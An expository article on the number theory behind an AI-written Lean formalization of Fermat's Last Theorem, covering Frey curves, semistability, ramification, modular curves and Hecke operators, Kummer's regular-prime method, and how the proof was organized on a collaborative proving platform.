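# The mathematics in Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

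## Background: the theorem, Wiles's strategy and the Lean proof

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. (For n = 2 there are infinitely many solutions, such as 3² + 4² = 5².) Pierre de Fermat wrote the claim in the margin of a book around 1637. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, alongside a paper with Richard Taylor that closed a gap in his original argument. In August 2026 Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote out a proof along the same lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a mathematical argument. It is the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem.

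Before Wiles, mathematicians mostly worked on one exponent at a time. A solution with exponent n gives a solution with exponent p for any divisor p of n, because aⁿ is the p-th power of a^(n/p), so only n = 4 and the odd primes need a proof. Fermat proved the case n = 4 and Euler n = 3. In 1847 Ernst Kummer proved the theorem for the regular primes, a large class that includes every odd prime below 100 except 37, 59 and 67. By 1993 computers had verified all exponents below four million, according to Andrew Sutherland's MIT lecture notes, *Fermat's Last Theorem* (2022). Unlike these methods, Wiles's strategy covers all exponents at once. It turns a supposed solution into an elliptic curve and shows that no such curve can exist.

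### The objects in the argument

An elliptic curve over the rational numbers is the set of solutions of a cubic equation such as

y² = x³ + x² + 3x − 1,

where the cubic on the right has no repeated root, together with one extra point "at infinity". This curve comes from lecture slides at the University of Warwick, and under the name E₄₄ it can illustrate most of what follows. The point (1, 2) lies on it, since 4 = 1 + 1 + 3 − 1. The points of an elliptic curve form a group: the point at infinity is zero, and any three points on a straight line add up to zero. The line y = 2x meets E₄₄ only at (1, 2), and meets it there three times over, because putting 2x for y turns the equation into (x − 1)³ = 0. So three times the point (1, 2) is zero. It is a torsion point of order 3.

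Reducing the curve modulo a prime ℓ means treating its equation as an equation modulo ℓ, which has finitely many solutions. Modulo 5 the equation has eight solutions, and the point at infinity makes nine points. The Frobenius trace is a_ℓ = ℓ + 1 − (number of points), so a₅ = 6 − 9 = −3. At most primes the reduced curve is still smooth, and the reduction is called good. At the others, the bad primes, the reduced curve has either a node, where it crosses itself (multiplicative reduction), or a cusp, where it comes to a sharp point (additive reduction). Modulo 11 the cubic factors as (x + 2)²(x − 3), which gives E₄₄ a node at x = −2. The conductor of a curve is a whole number that records its bad primes. A prime with a node divides it exactly once, and a prime with a cusp divides it at least twice. E₄₄ has conductor 44 = 2² · 11. A curve without cusps at any prime is called semistable, and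 E₄₄ is not semistable because it has a cusp at 2.

The absolute Galois group of the rationals consists of the symmetries of the algebraic numbers, which are the roots of polynomials with rational coefficients. A symmetry is a permutation that respects addition and multiplication. Each one sends √2 either to itself or to −√2, since those are the two roots of x² − 2. For each prime ℓ, the group contains Frobenius elements, written Frob_ℓ, which act like raising to the ℓ-th power modulo ℓ. For example, Frob₇ fixes √2 because 2 is a square modulo 7 (3² = 9 leaves remainder 2), while Frob₅ sends √2 to −√2 because 2 is not a square modulo 5.

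This group is too large to study directly, so number theorists study how it acts on small objects. For a prime p, the p² points P of an elliptic curve with pP = 0 have algebraic coordinates and form a two-dimensional space over the field with p elements. Each Galois symmetry permutes these points and respects their addition, so it acts as a 2×2 matrix with entries modulo p. The resulting map from the Galois group to matrices is called the mod p representation of the curve. At a prime ℓ of good reduction other than p, the matrix of Frob_ℓ has trace a_ℓ and determinant ℓ, both modulo p, so counting the curve's points modulo ℓ determines the trace.

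For E₄₄ and p = 3, every symmetry fixes the point (1, 2) because its coordinates are rational. In a basis that starts with this point, each matrix therefore has first column (1, 0). The matrix of Frob_ℓ then has 1 and ℓ on its diagonal, so its trace is 1 + ℓ. The point counts agree with this, since a₅ = −3 and 1 + 5 = 6 differ by a multiple of 3, as do a₇ = 2 and 1 + 7 = 8. A representation is reducible if it preserves a line, as this one does, and irreducible otherwise.

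Modular forms come from a different part of mathematics, complex analysis. A modular form of weight 2 and level N is a smooth complex function f on the upper half of the complex plane that satisfies

f((αz + β)/(γz + δ)) = (γz + δ)² f(z)

for all whole numbers α, β, γ, δ with αδ − βγ = 1 and γ divisible by N, along with a condition on its growth. These substitutions make up the group Γ₀(N). One of them is z ↦ z + 1, so f repeats itself and has a series in powers of q = e^(2πiz). A cusp form is a modular form that vanishes at the boundary points of the half-plane, the cusps. Certain linear maps, the Hecke operators, carry the space of cusp forms into itself, and an eigenform is a form that each of them merely multiplies by a number. After scaling so that the series begins with q, the number for the Hecke operator at ℓ is the coefficient of q^ℓ. At level 44 there is exactly one eigenform that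 does not already come from a smaller level:

q + q³ − 3q⁵ + 2q⁷ − 2q⁹ − q¹¹ − 4q¹³ + …

The coefficient of q⁵ is −3, the same as the trace obtained by counting nine points modulo 5. The coefficients and traces agree at every prime of good reduction, which is what it means for E₄₄ to be modular. Asher (2026) found in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* that Claude's Lean code also defines modularity this way. The definition requires an eigenform whose coefficients equal the curve's traces at primes of good reduction that do not divide the level.

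A mod p representation is modular if the coefficients of some eigenform match its traces modulo a prime above p. This is a weaker condition, and eigenforms of different levels can satisfy it for the same representation. The Warwick slides compare E₄₄ with a curve of conductor 132. At the primes 7, 13, 17 and 19, the traces of E₄₄ are 2, −4, 6 and 8, while those of the second curve are 2, 6, −4 and −2. The two lists differ only by multiples of 5, and the curves have the same mod 5 representation. An eigenform of level 132 can therefore be replaced by one of level 44 without changing the representation. This kind of replacement is called level lowering, and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ends with one.

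### The argument in six steps

1. Suppose that a counterexample exists. It yields whole numbers with no common factor and a prime p such that a^p + b^p = c^p. Claude's proof runs the steps below only for p ≥ 17 and takes the smaller odd primes from flt-regular, an earlier Lean proof of the theorem for regular exponents.

2. Form the Frey curve, y² = x(x − a^p)(x + b^p). With a and b arranged so that b is even and a leaves remainder 3 on division by 4, it is semistable, and its conductor is the product of the primes dividing abc. Its minimal discriminant, a number divisible by exactly the primes of bad reduction, is (abc)^(2p)/2⁸. Apart from the factor 2⁸ this is a perfect p-th power, which is very odd for a curve with so small a conductor.

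3. Show that the mod p representation of the Frey curve is irreducible. This follows from Barry Mazur's work of the 1970s on the rational points of modular curves.

4. Show that the Frey curve is modular. Wiles starts at the prime 3, where a theorem of Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell says that an irreducible mod 3 representation of an elliptic curve is modular. A modularity lifting theorem then carries modularity from the representation to the curve itself. Its core is an equation R = T between a ring R that parametrizes lifts of the representation and a ring T, built from Hecke operators, that parametrizes the modular ones. If the mod 3 representation is reducible, Wiles switches to the prime 5 by way of a second curve with the same mod 5 representation.

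5. Lower the level. By a theorem of Kenneth Ribet, an odd prime can drop out of the level when its exponent in the minimal discriminant is a multiple of p. For the Frey curve every odd prime qualifies. The prime 2 does not, because of the factor 2⁸, and so the mod p representation comes from an eigenform of weight 2 and level 2.

6. There is no such eigenform. The dimension of the space of weight-2 cusp forms of level 2 equals the genus of the modular curve X₀(2), which is zero. The counterexample in step 1 cannot exist.

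Ribet proved his theorem in 1986, which left only step 4 unproved. According to MIT's notes, mathematicians took the link to Fermat as a sign of how hard modularity would be to prove. To prove Fermat's Last Theorem, Wiles needed modularity only for semistable elliptic curves. The proof for all elliptic curves over the rationals came six years after his 1993 announcement, as Darmon (2007) recounts in *A Proof of the Full Shimura-Taniyama-Weil Conjecture Is Announced*.

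### What it means to formalize a proof

Unlike a published proof, a formal proof can't cite other papers or skip steps that experts could fill in. Formalizing a theorem in Lean means writing its definitions, statement and whole proof as code, relying only on results that someone has already formalized. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, and a small core program, the kernel, checks that the proof has the type it should.

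A Lean proof can build on Mathlib, the community library of formalized mathematics for Lean 4. Imperial College London's *A Blueprint for Fermat's Last Theorem* estimates that Mathlib covers most of an undergraduate mathematics degree and parts of several master's courses. It includes the definitions and basic properties of elliptic curves and modular forms, but nearly everything in steps 3 to 5 is well beyond what it contains.

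Lean has two ways to use a statement without proving it. One is the placeholder `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof:

```lean
theorem bad : 2 + 2 = 5 := by sorry
```

Lean compiles this line with only a warning. This helps with planning, because an author can state twenty lemmas, check that together they imply the goal, and prove them afterwards. The other way to use a statement without proving it is to declare it as an axiom, which Lean then takes as true. Lean can list every axiom on which a theorem rests, and a leftover `sorry` shows up in that list. Claude's proof contains no `sorry` and rests on the three axioms that Mathlib uses. The axioms are that equivalent propositions are equal, that one can choose an element from any nonempty type, and that related elements become equal in a quotient.

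The kernel certifies that a proof establishes its statement, but not that the statement expresses what its author meant, a distinction Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Prove2Me*. This is a small worry for Fermat's Last Theorem itself, because its Lean statement is easy to read: `a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n` for positive natural numbers and n at least 3. It is a larger worry for the intermediate theorems, whose statements involve long chains of definitions. A badly chosen definition there could not make the final theorem false, but it could mean that a theorem named after Mazur or Ribet is not quite the one he proved.

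### The run of August 2026

Claude worked on the proof from 7 to 17 August 2026, and Anthropic announced it on 4 September in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Some earlier attempts had failed because the agents (copies of the model working in parallel) lost track of the state of the project and stopped cooperating well. Code from those attempts makes up about 7% of the final code, excluding boilerplate. The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform from Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng and his collaborators at Columbia University and elsewhere.

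Each card on Prove2Me contains one theorem statement and, once the platform has accepted one, its proof. Chen and colleagues keep the statement and proof in separate files. An agent posts a statement that ends in `sorry`, and from then on nobody can alter it. Any agent may submit a proof or a disproof. A proof may use other cards that are still open, so an agent facing a hard theorem can split it into easier ones, show that they suffice, and leave them for others. The hard theorem counts as proved once all the cards its proof depends on are proved. Dozens of agents can therefore work on distant parts of the argument at once, and large theorems tend to be proved suddenly, when the last small card they depend on is proved.

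The finished proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas local to individual proof files, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run with excerpts from Claude's reasoning. The proof is about 13 million lines of Lean, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate, and is more than five times the size of Mathlib. Humans wrote only the one-line Lean statement of the goal and contributed no mathematics, but they occasionally set priorities. Anthropic quotes one of Peng's instructions, "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon."

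| Part of the argument | Step in the outline | When Claude finished it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the Taylor–Wiles primes, an ingredient of R = T | 4 | Day 1 (7 August) |
| Mazur's torsion theorem for points of order 19 | 3 | Day 2 (8 August) |
| The switch from 3 to 5 | 4 | By Day 2 (8 August) |
| Irreducibility of the Frey curve's mod p representation | 3 | Day 5 (11 August) |
| The central level-switching step in Ribet's argument | 5 | Day 8 (14 August) |
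| The needed case of the Langlands–Tunnell theorem | 4 | Day 11 (17 August), 11:05 am |
| Modularity lifting, level lowering and the final theorem | 4, 5 and 6 | Day 11 (17 August), 10:00 pm |

The times are US Eastern. The dates don't reliably show how difficult each part was, since a part could be nearly complete for days while one card remained open. Modularity lifting and level lowering closed in the same minute as Fermat's Last Theorem. The team then recompiled all the cards from source outside the platform, built them as a single Lean project, and ran two independent checking tools on the result.

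### The 1995 route and the modern one

Claude followed a 1995 exposition by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor (usually called DDT), which sets out the argument of Wiles and of Taylor and Wiles, along with its background. A project led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London was already formalizing a different proof, following a route planned by Taylor. That project is funded until September 2029. Both proofs start from the Frey curve and use Mazur's theorem to show that the curve's mod p representation is irreducible, but they differ after that step.

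Imperial College London's *Towards a Lean proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* aims to prove that the Frey curve's representation is reducible, which directly contradicts Mazur's theorem. It uses "hardly ramified" representations, which satisfy strong restrictions at every prime and include the Frey curve's. One of the claims it needs about them reduces to a result of Jean-Marc Fontaine from the 1980s. The deeper claims need a more general form of modularity lifting than Wiles's, with later refinements by Mark Kisin and others. This route avoids Langlands–Tunnell and Ribet's theorem, and it never brings the Frey curve down to level 2.

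For now, however, in its first phase, the project assumes many results that were in print by the end of 1989. The *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint* names Mazur's torsion theorem and Langlands's cyclic base change theorem among them. Claude's proof does not assume any such results. Buzzard acknowledged the difference on the day of the announcement in a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026). He wrote that he had promised his funder only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, whereas Claude's code proves all of it. He also thought that mathematicians learned essentially nothing new about the theorem from the formalization, and he had already been 99.9% sure that the proof was right.

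The choice of route determined which mathematics was formalized in Lean. Claude had to prove cases of Langlands–Tunnell and of Ribet's theorem that Buzzard's project at Imperial would never have needed. The general modularity lifting theorem that the modern proof depends on still has to be formalized, and the readable guide to that proof that the project has promised still has to be written.

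## From a counterexample to the Frey curve

For the Frey curve to have the properties the proof needs, the exponent in the supposed solution must be a prime of at least 5, the three numbers must have no common factor, and two of them must satisfy conditions modulo 2 and 4. The first part of Claude's proof reduces any counterexample to this form. Anthropic credits this reduction to the blueprint of Buzzard's project at Imperial.

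### Reducing the exponent

A solution with exponent n gives one for each divisor of n, and every n ≥ 3 is divisible by 4 or by an odd prime. Mathlib's *Statement of Fermat's Last Theorem* contains this step as the lemma `FermatLastTheoremWith.mono`.

Mathlib also contains the theorem for exponents 3 and 4. *A complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes in Lean* (Best, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2025) reports that the case n = 4 was already there when work on flt-regular began. Ruben Van de Velde, a coauthor, proved the case n = 3, and the proof later moved from that project into Mathlib. If 3 divides none of a, b and c, each of their cubes leaves remainder 1 or 8 when divided by 9. Then a³ + b³ leaves remainder 0, 2 or 7, so it cannot equal c³. For the case where 3 divides at least one of them, Imperial College London's *Fermat Last Theorem in the case n = 3* describes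 a proof that adjoins a complex cube root of 1 to the whole numbers and studies a more general equation there.

That leaves the primes from 5 upwards. Claude's Frey curve argument excludes 5, 7, 11 and 13, as Buzzard notes in his Xena post. The restriction comes from the irreducibility step, where Mazur's argument uses a point whose order is the numerator of (p − 1)/12. That order is 1 for 5, 7 and 13. The argument would work for 11, but it isn't needed there because Kummer's theorem covers all four primes, which are regular.

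### Regular primes

Kummer's method starts by factoring the left side of x^p + y^p = z^p. If ζ is a complex p-th root of 1 other than 1 itself, then

x^p + y^p = (x + y)(x + ζy)(x + ζ²y) … (x + ζ^(p−1)y).

The factors lie in the ring Z[ζ], which consists of the sums of whole-number multiples of powers of ζ. Suppose that numbers in this ring had unique prime factorizations and that no two of the factors shared a prime. Since the product of the factors is a p-th power, each factor would be a p-th power times a unit (a number in the ring whose inverse is also in the ring). Kummer could derive a contradiction from this strong restriction on x and y.

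Unique factorization fails in Z[ζ] for every prime p above 19, but we can recover it by working with ideals instead of numbers. An ideal is a nonempty set of elements of the ring that is closed under addition and under multiplication by any element of the ring. It is principal if it consists of the multiples of a single number. Nonzero ideals factor uniquely into prime ideals, so the multiples of x + ζy form the p-th power of some ideal I. To return to numbers, we need to know that I is principal.

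The class number h_p measures how far this can fail. Two nonzero ideals belong to the same class if multiplying each by a suitable principal ideal makes them equal, and the classes form a finite group with h_p elements. The identity of this group is the class of principal ideals. A prime p is regular if it does not divide h_p. If I^p is principal, the order of the class of I divides both p and h_p, so when p is regular the order is 1 and I is principal.

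Conrad's *Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes* gives the class number as 1 for every prime up to 19, so all of these primes are regular. For 23 the class number is 3, so 23 is also regular, even though unique factorization fails. The first irregular prime, 37, has class number 37.

In Lean, regularity is a hypothesis of the theorem from flt-regular:

```lean
theorem flt_regular {p : ℕ} [Fact p.Prime]
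    (hreg : IsRegularPrime p) (hodd : p ≠ 2) :
    FermatLastTheoremFor p
```

Applying the theorem for regular primes to 13 requires a Lean proof that 13 is regular. Best and colleagues proved that 5 is regular using Minkowski's bound; every ideal class contains an ideal whose size is at most this bound. For p = 5 the bound is less than 2, and the only nonzero ideal that small is the whole ring, so the class number is 1 and 5 is regular. The bound grows quickly with p, so there are many more ideals to check by hand for larger primes, but they later proved that 7, 11 and 13 are regular too.

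Kummer also found a test that is faster on paper. An odd prime p is regular exactly when it divides none of the numerators of the Bernoulli numbers B₂, B₄, …, B_(p−3), a sequence of fractions that is easy to compute. The first five are 1/6, −1/30, 1/42, −1/30 and 5/66. The test for 13 uses all five, and 13 divides none of their numerators. The tests for 5, 7 and 11 use only the first one, two and four respectively, whose numerators are all 1 or −1, so all four primes are regular. Best and colleagues had not yet formalized this test when they published their paper.

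Every exponent therefore has a proof:

| Exponent | Method | Where the Lean proof comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Fermat's argument | Mathlib |
| 3 | Euler's case, by way of cube roots of 1 | Mathlib |
| 5, 7, 11 and 13 | Kummer's theorem for regular primes | flt-regular |
| Primes p ≥ 17 | Frey curve, modularity and level lowering | Claude's proof |
| All other n ≥ 3 | Reduction to a divisor in one of the rows above | Mathlib |

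### The Frey package

Suppose a^p + b^p = c^p for a prime p of at least 5. A prime that divides two of the three numbers a, b and c also divides the third, so after dividing out common factors, no two of them share a prime factor. Exactly one of the three is then even, because two even numbers would share the factor 2, and all three can't be odd since the sum of two odd numbers is even.

The next step is to arrange for b to be the even number. If a is even, swap a and b. If c is even, use the fact that p is odd, which lets a minus sign pass through the p-th power, and rewrite the equation as

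a^p + (−c)^p = (−b)^p.

The even number is now in the second position, but some of the numbers may be negative. Since a is odd, its remainder on division by 4 is 1 or 3. If the remainder is 1, changing the sign of all three numbers makes it 3.

Lean stores the result in a structure, a bundle of data together with proofs about the data. Imperial College London's *Frey packages* defines it with these fields:

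```lean
structure FreyPackage where
  a : ℤ
  b : ℤ
  c : ℤ
  ha0 : a ≠ 0
  hb0 : b ≠ 0
  hc0 : c ≠ 0
  p : ℕ
  pp : Nat.Prime p
  hp5 : 5 ≤ p
  hFLT : a ^ p + b ^ p = c ^ p
  hgcdab : gcd a b = 1
  ha4 : (a : ZMod 4) = 3
  hb2 : (b : ZMod 2) = 0
```

The last two fields are the conditions on remainders, since `ZMod 4` is the ring of whole numbers modulo 4. The structure records only that a and b have no common factor, and the corresponding facts about c are separate theorems. The file's main theorem is that if Fermat's Last Theorem is false, a Frey package exists. The conditions were chosen to match a section of a 1987 paper by Jean-Pierre Serre, which works out the properties of the Frey curve.

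Later parts of Claude's proof take a Frey package as an input. Asher found that the Lean definition of a modular mod p representation applies only to the curve of a Frey package, so it cannot be stated for an ordinary elliptic curve such as E₄₄. Since Fermat's Last Theorem is true, there are no Frey packages, and a theorem that begins "for every Frey package" is trivially true once the full proof is finished. The theorem's mathematical content is in its own proof, which could not assume that no Frey packages exist.

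### The discriminant and the bad primes

Write A = a^p, B = b^p and C = c^p, so that A + B = C. The Frey curve is

y² = x(x − A)(x + B).

The cubic has roots 0, A and −B, whose differences are A, B and C, up to sign. An odd prime is bad for the curve exactly when two of the roots coincide modulo that prime, that is, when the prime divides ABC. All three roots never coincide, because A and B have no common factor. A cusp would require all three to coincide, so the curve has a node at every bad odd prime.

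The prime 2 needs a different equation. Put 4x for x and 8y + 4x for y, and divide by 64. The result is

y² + xy = x³ + ((B − A − 1)/4)x² − (AB/16)x.

The Lean file defines the curve by this equation. The conditions in the Frey package make both fractions whole numbers. Since a is 3 modulo 4 and p is odd, A is also 3 modulo 4, so A + 1 is a multiple of 4. Since b is even and p is at least 5, B is a multiple of 32. With exponent 3, B might be divisible by 8 but not by 16. The *FLT Overview Notes*, which treat general triples A + B = C, find a cusp at 2 whenever 16 does not divide B.

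The first equation has discriminant 16(ABC)². The change of variables divides it by 2¹², which gives

Δ = (ABC)²/2⁸ = (abc)^(2p)/2⁸.

A second quantity, c₄, distinguishes nodes from cusps. At a prime that divides Δ, the curve has a cusp if the prime also divides c₄ and a node if it does not. For the new equation,

c₄ = A² + AB + B².

Suppose a prime ℓ divides ABC. Then ℓ divides exactly one of A, B and C. If ℓ divides A, then c₄ ≡ B² (mod ℓ). If ℓ divides B, then c₄ ≡ A² (mod ℓ). If ℓ divides C, then B ≡ −A (mod ℓ), so again c₄ ≡ A² (mod ℓ). In each case ℓ does not divide c₄. The reduction of the curve modulo every bad prime, including 2, therefore has a node, so the curve is semistable.

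The same calculation shows that Δ is the minimal discriminant. A further change of variables could make Δ smaller only by dividing it by ℓ¹² for some prime ℓ, which would also divide c₄ by ℓ⁴. No prime that divides Δ divides c₄, so no such change exists. The conductor is the product of the distinct primes dividing abc. These include 2, since the exponent of 2 in Δ is at least 2 · 5 − 8 = 2.

The exponent of an odd prime ℓ in Δ is 2p times its exponent in abc, so it is a multiple of p. Imperial's Lean file proves this in terms of the j-invariant, c₄³/Δ. No bad prime divides c₄, so when ℓ is bad, its exponent in j is the negative of its exponent in Δ. The exponent of 2 in Δ is 2p times its exponent in b, minus 8, which is not a multiple of p because p does not divide 8.

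### An example: 3 + 32 = 35

No Frey package exists, but the formulas apply to any triple A + B = C in which A leaves remainder 3 modulo 4 and 32 divides B. Take A = 3, B = 32 and C = 35. The curve is y² = x(x − 3)(x + 32), and the equation that works at 2 is

y² + xy = x³ + 7x² − 6x.

Its discriminant is (3 · 32 · 35)²/2⁸ = 3360²/256 = 44100 = 2² · 3² · 5² · 7². Its c₄ is 9 + 96 + 1024 = 1129, which is not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. The curve therefore has a node at each of these four primes, its minimal discriminant is 44100, and its conductor is 210.

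The nodes at the odd primes are visible in the first equation, whose roots are 0, 3 and −32. The first two roots coincide modulo 3, and the last two coincide modulo 5 and 7 because they differ by 35. The conductor can be checked independently in the LMFDB, an online database of elliptic curves and modular forms, which lists the curve y² + xy = x³ + x² − 3x − 3 with conductor 210. A two-to-one isogeny, which is a map that respects addition of points, carries the example curve to this one, and curves related by an isogeny have the same conductor.

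The sign condition matters too. Changing all the signs gives −3 − 32 = −35 and the curve y² = x(x + 3)(x − 32). Here A = −3 leaves remainder 1 modulo 4, and the curve has a cusp at 2.

### Ramification of the mod p representation

The exponents in Δ determine how the mod p representation behaves at the bad primes. A prime ℓ ramifies in a field of algebraic numbers if the square of one of the field's prime ideals divides ℓ. For example, 5 ramifies in the field generated by √5, because 5 = (√5)². The mod p representation is unramified at ℓ if ℓ does not ramify in the field generated by the coordinates of the points P with pP = 0. The representation is unramified at every prime of good reduction other than p.

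At a prime ℓ where the curve has a node, a theorem of John Tate describes these points explicitly. It uses the ℓ-adic numbers, an extension of the rationals in which a number counts as small if a high power of ℓ divides it. Over this field, or an unramified extension of it, each point of the curve corresponds to a nonzero number, and two numbers give the same point if their quotient is a power of a fixed number t. Adding points corresponds to multiplying numbers. The number t equals ℓ^m u, where m is the exponent of ℓ in Δ and ℓ does not divide u.

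The condition pP = 0 now says that the p-th power of a number is a power of t. The solutions are the products of p-th roots of 1 with powers of a p-th root of t. For ℓ ≠ p, adjoining the p-th roots of 1 causes no ramification at ℓ, so everything depends on the p-th root of t:

- If p divides m, this root is ℓ^(m/p) times a p-th root of u. The first factor is an ordinary power of ℓ, and adjoining the second causes no ramification at ℓ.
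- If p does not divide m, the root involves a fractional power of ℓ, and ℓ ramifies for the same reason that 5 ramifies when one adjoins √5.

For the Frey curve, p divides m at every odd bad prime. The mod p representation is therefore unramified at every odd prime other than p, including those that divide abc. At 2, p does not divide m, so the representation ramifies. Some Galois symmetry fixes the p-th roots of 1 but multiplies a p-th root of t by a p-th root of 1 other than 1 itself. In a suitable basis, this symmetry acts as the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1).

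According to Anthropic, this contrast came up on Day 4 of the August run, when Claude was checking a lemma that needed a prime where the representation certainly ramifies. Claude worked out that no odd bad prime of the Frey curve met the condition on the exponent, but that 2 did. However, the lemma was stated for all semistable curves, and Claude concluded that proving it for them would need Ribet's level lowering.

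The prime p always ramifies, because the determinant of the representation records how each symmetry acts on the p-th roots of 1, and adjoining those roots causes ramification at p. The appropriate condition at p is that the representation is finite flat. Roughly, this means that equations with p-adic integer coefficients describe the group of points with pP = 0, and that reducing these equations modulo p loses no solutions, counted with multiplicity. The p-th roots of 1 are the simplest example. They are the p solutions of x^p = 1, and modulo p this equation becomes (x − 1)^p = 0, whose single solution counts p times.

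If p does not divide abc, the Frey curve has good reduction at p, so its mod p representation is finite flat. If p divides abc, Tate's description applies with ℓ = p. Since p divides m, one can replace the p-th root of t by a p-th root of u. The equation x^p = u again keeps all its solutions modulo p, and they are nonzero, so reduction preserves the group structure and the representation is also finite flat.

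The curve from 3 + 32 = 35, by contrast, has minimal discriminant 44100 = 2² · 3² · 5² · 7², and no prime p ≥ 5 divides the exponent 2. Its mod 17 representation, for instance, ramifies at 2, 3, 5, 7 and 17. Its mod 5 representation ramifies at 2, 3 and 7 and is not finite flat at 5. The number 32 = 2⁵ is a fifth power, and the exponent of 2 in the discriminant agrees with the Frey formula for p = 5 and b = 2. But 3 and 35 are not fifth powers, so the exponents at 3, 5 and 7 are not multiples of 5.

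Suppose instead that the three numbers were 17th powers and that abc were 210, up to sign. The conductor would still be 210, but the minimal discriminant would rise from 44100 to 210³⁴/2⁸, or about 3.5 × 10⁷⁶. The exponents at 3, 5 and 7 would all be 34. The curve would still have bad reduction at these primes, but its mod 17 representation would ramify only at 2 and 17 and would be finite flat at 17. Ribet's theorem uses the lack of ramification at 3, 5 and 7 to remove them from the level.

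## Modular curves, their Jacobians and the Galois representations of eigenforms

Modularity lifting and level lowering both compare the mod p representation of an elliptic curve with the representation of an eigenform. The curve's representation comes from its torsion points. An eigenform is a complex function on the upper half-plane, where the Galois group has nothing to act on. Martin Eichler and Goro Shimura solved this for weight 2 by finding each eigenform of level N in the Jacobian J₀(N), an algebraic object whose torsion points have algebraic coordinates. Wiles, in *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem*, credits the resulting theorem to them and its extension to higher weights to Pierre Deligne.

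### The modular curve X₀(N)

If we treat two points of the upper half-plane as the same whenever a substitution z ↦ (αz + β)/(γz + δ) in Γ₀(N) carries one to the other, we get a surface with finitely many punctures. Filling each puncture with a point, called a cusp, gives the closed surface X₀(N).

A substitution multiplies the values of a weight-2 cusp form f by (γz + δ)², so f is not quite a function on this surface. The substitution's derivative is 1/(γz + δ)², so the two factors cancel in the expression f(z) dz. Weight-2 cusp forms therefore correspond to holomorphic differentials on X₀(N), which one can integrate along paths on the surface. The space of these differentials has dimension equal to the surface's genus, its number of holes. Ribet's *Galois Representations and Modular Forms* gives this dimension as zero for every level up to 10 and one for level 11.

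The genus at level 11 takes one line to compute. The surface X₀(11) covers X₀(1), which is a sphere, with 12 sheets. Above one point of the sphere the sheets meet in four groups of three, above another they meet in six pairs, and above the cusp eleven of them meet while the twelfth stays separate. A group of k sheets contributes k − 1 to the Riemann–Hurwitz formula, which gives

2g − 2 = 12 · (−2) + 4 · 2 + 6 · 1 + 10 = 0,

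so the genus g is 1. Up to scaling there is one cusp form of level 11, and Ribet gives it as a product:

q (1 − q)² (1 − q¹¹)² (1 − q²)² (1 − q²²)² … = q − 2q² − q³ + 2q⁴ + q⁵ + 2q⁶ − 2q⁷ − …

So far X₀(N) is only a complex surface. To find equations for it with rational coefficients, one uses the fact that its points classify elliptic curves. A point z of the half-plane gives the elliptic curve obtained from the complex numbers by treating 1 and z as zero, and the number 1/N generates a cyclic subgroup of order N on that curve. Two values of z give the same curve and subgroup, up to isomorphism, exactly when Γ₀(N) carries one value to the other. Apart from the cusps, then, the points of X₀(N) are pairs (E, C) of an elliptic curve and a cyclic subgroup of order N. Such pairs make sense over the rationals and over finite fields, and so does X₀(N). For level 11 the curve has the equation

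y² + y = x³ − x² − 10x − 20.

Functions on X₀(N) have series in q, as cusp forms do. If a cusp form has rational coefficients, they have a common denominator, but the rational coefficients of a function on X₀(N) may not. According to Anthropic, on Day 3 of the August run Claude was planning a proof that assumed a common denominator for certain modular functions, and another agent objected. Claude tested the assumption on j/(pj + 1), where j is the j-invariant, whose series begins with 1/q. The series for 1/(pj + 1) begins with q/p, and the powers of p in the denominators of later coefficients grow without limit. Claude abandoned the planned proof but noted that the statement itself might still be true.

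### Hecke operators and the Jacobian

For a prime ℓ that does not divide N, the Hecke operator T_ℓ sends a pair (E, C) to ℓ + 1 pairs, one for each subgroup D of order ℓ in the elliptic curve E. Each pair consists of the quotient curve E/D, in which the points of D become zero, and the image of C in E/D.

On cusp forms, the coefficient of qⁿ in T_ℓ f is a_(ℓn) + ℓ a_(n/ℓ), where the second term appears only if ℓ divides n. Applying T₂ to the form of level 11 gives a₂ = −2 as the new coefficient of q and a₄ + 2a₁ = 2 + 2 = 4 as the new coefficient of q². Both are −2 times the original coefficients. Since the space is one-dimensional, T₂ multiplies the whole form by −2.

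T_ℓ sends each point of X₀(N) to ℓ + 1 points, so it becomes a map only on a larger object in which points can be added. The Jacobian of a curve consists of formal sums of its points, such as P + Q − 2R, whose coefficients add up to zero. A sum counts as zero if some function on the curve has exactly those zeros and poles. The Jacobian of a curve of genus g is an abelian variety of dimension g, that is, a projective variety with a group law. Elliptic curves are the abelian varieties of dimension 1. J₀(N) is the Jacobian of X₀(N). An elliptic curve is its own Jacobian, so J₀(11) is X₀(11) itself, the curve y² + y = x³ − x² − 10x − 20, and T₂ sends each point P on it to −2P.

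Over the complex numbers, one can build J₀(N) as a g-dimensional space divided by a lattice, much as above for elliptic curves. That isn't enough here, because a complex number has no remainder modulo ℓ. The argument needs J₀(N) as a scheme, an object assembled from rings, whose equations can have coefficients in the rationals, the whole numbers or a finite field. Anthropic reports that one of Peng's few instructions during the run was "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority."

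Imperial College London noted in its plan for the modern proof that Lean did not even have a definition of a curve over a field. According to the same plan, Lean's algebraic geometry in May 2024 was too limited to express the first sentence of Mazur's 1977 paper, which concerns group schemes over the integers. Claude later listed modular curves, their Jacobians and Néron models among the things it had built because Mathlib lacked them.

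### Reduction and Néron models

At a prime ℓ that does not divide N, the reductions of X₀(N) and J₀(N) are smooth, and the reduced curve still classifies pairs (E, C) over fields of characteristic ℓ. If ℓ divides N, the natural model of X₀(N) reduces to a curve with several components. Modulo 11, for instance, X₀(11) becomes two lines that cross at two points.

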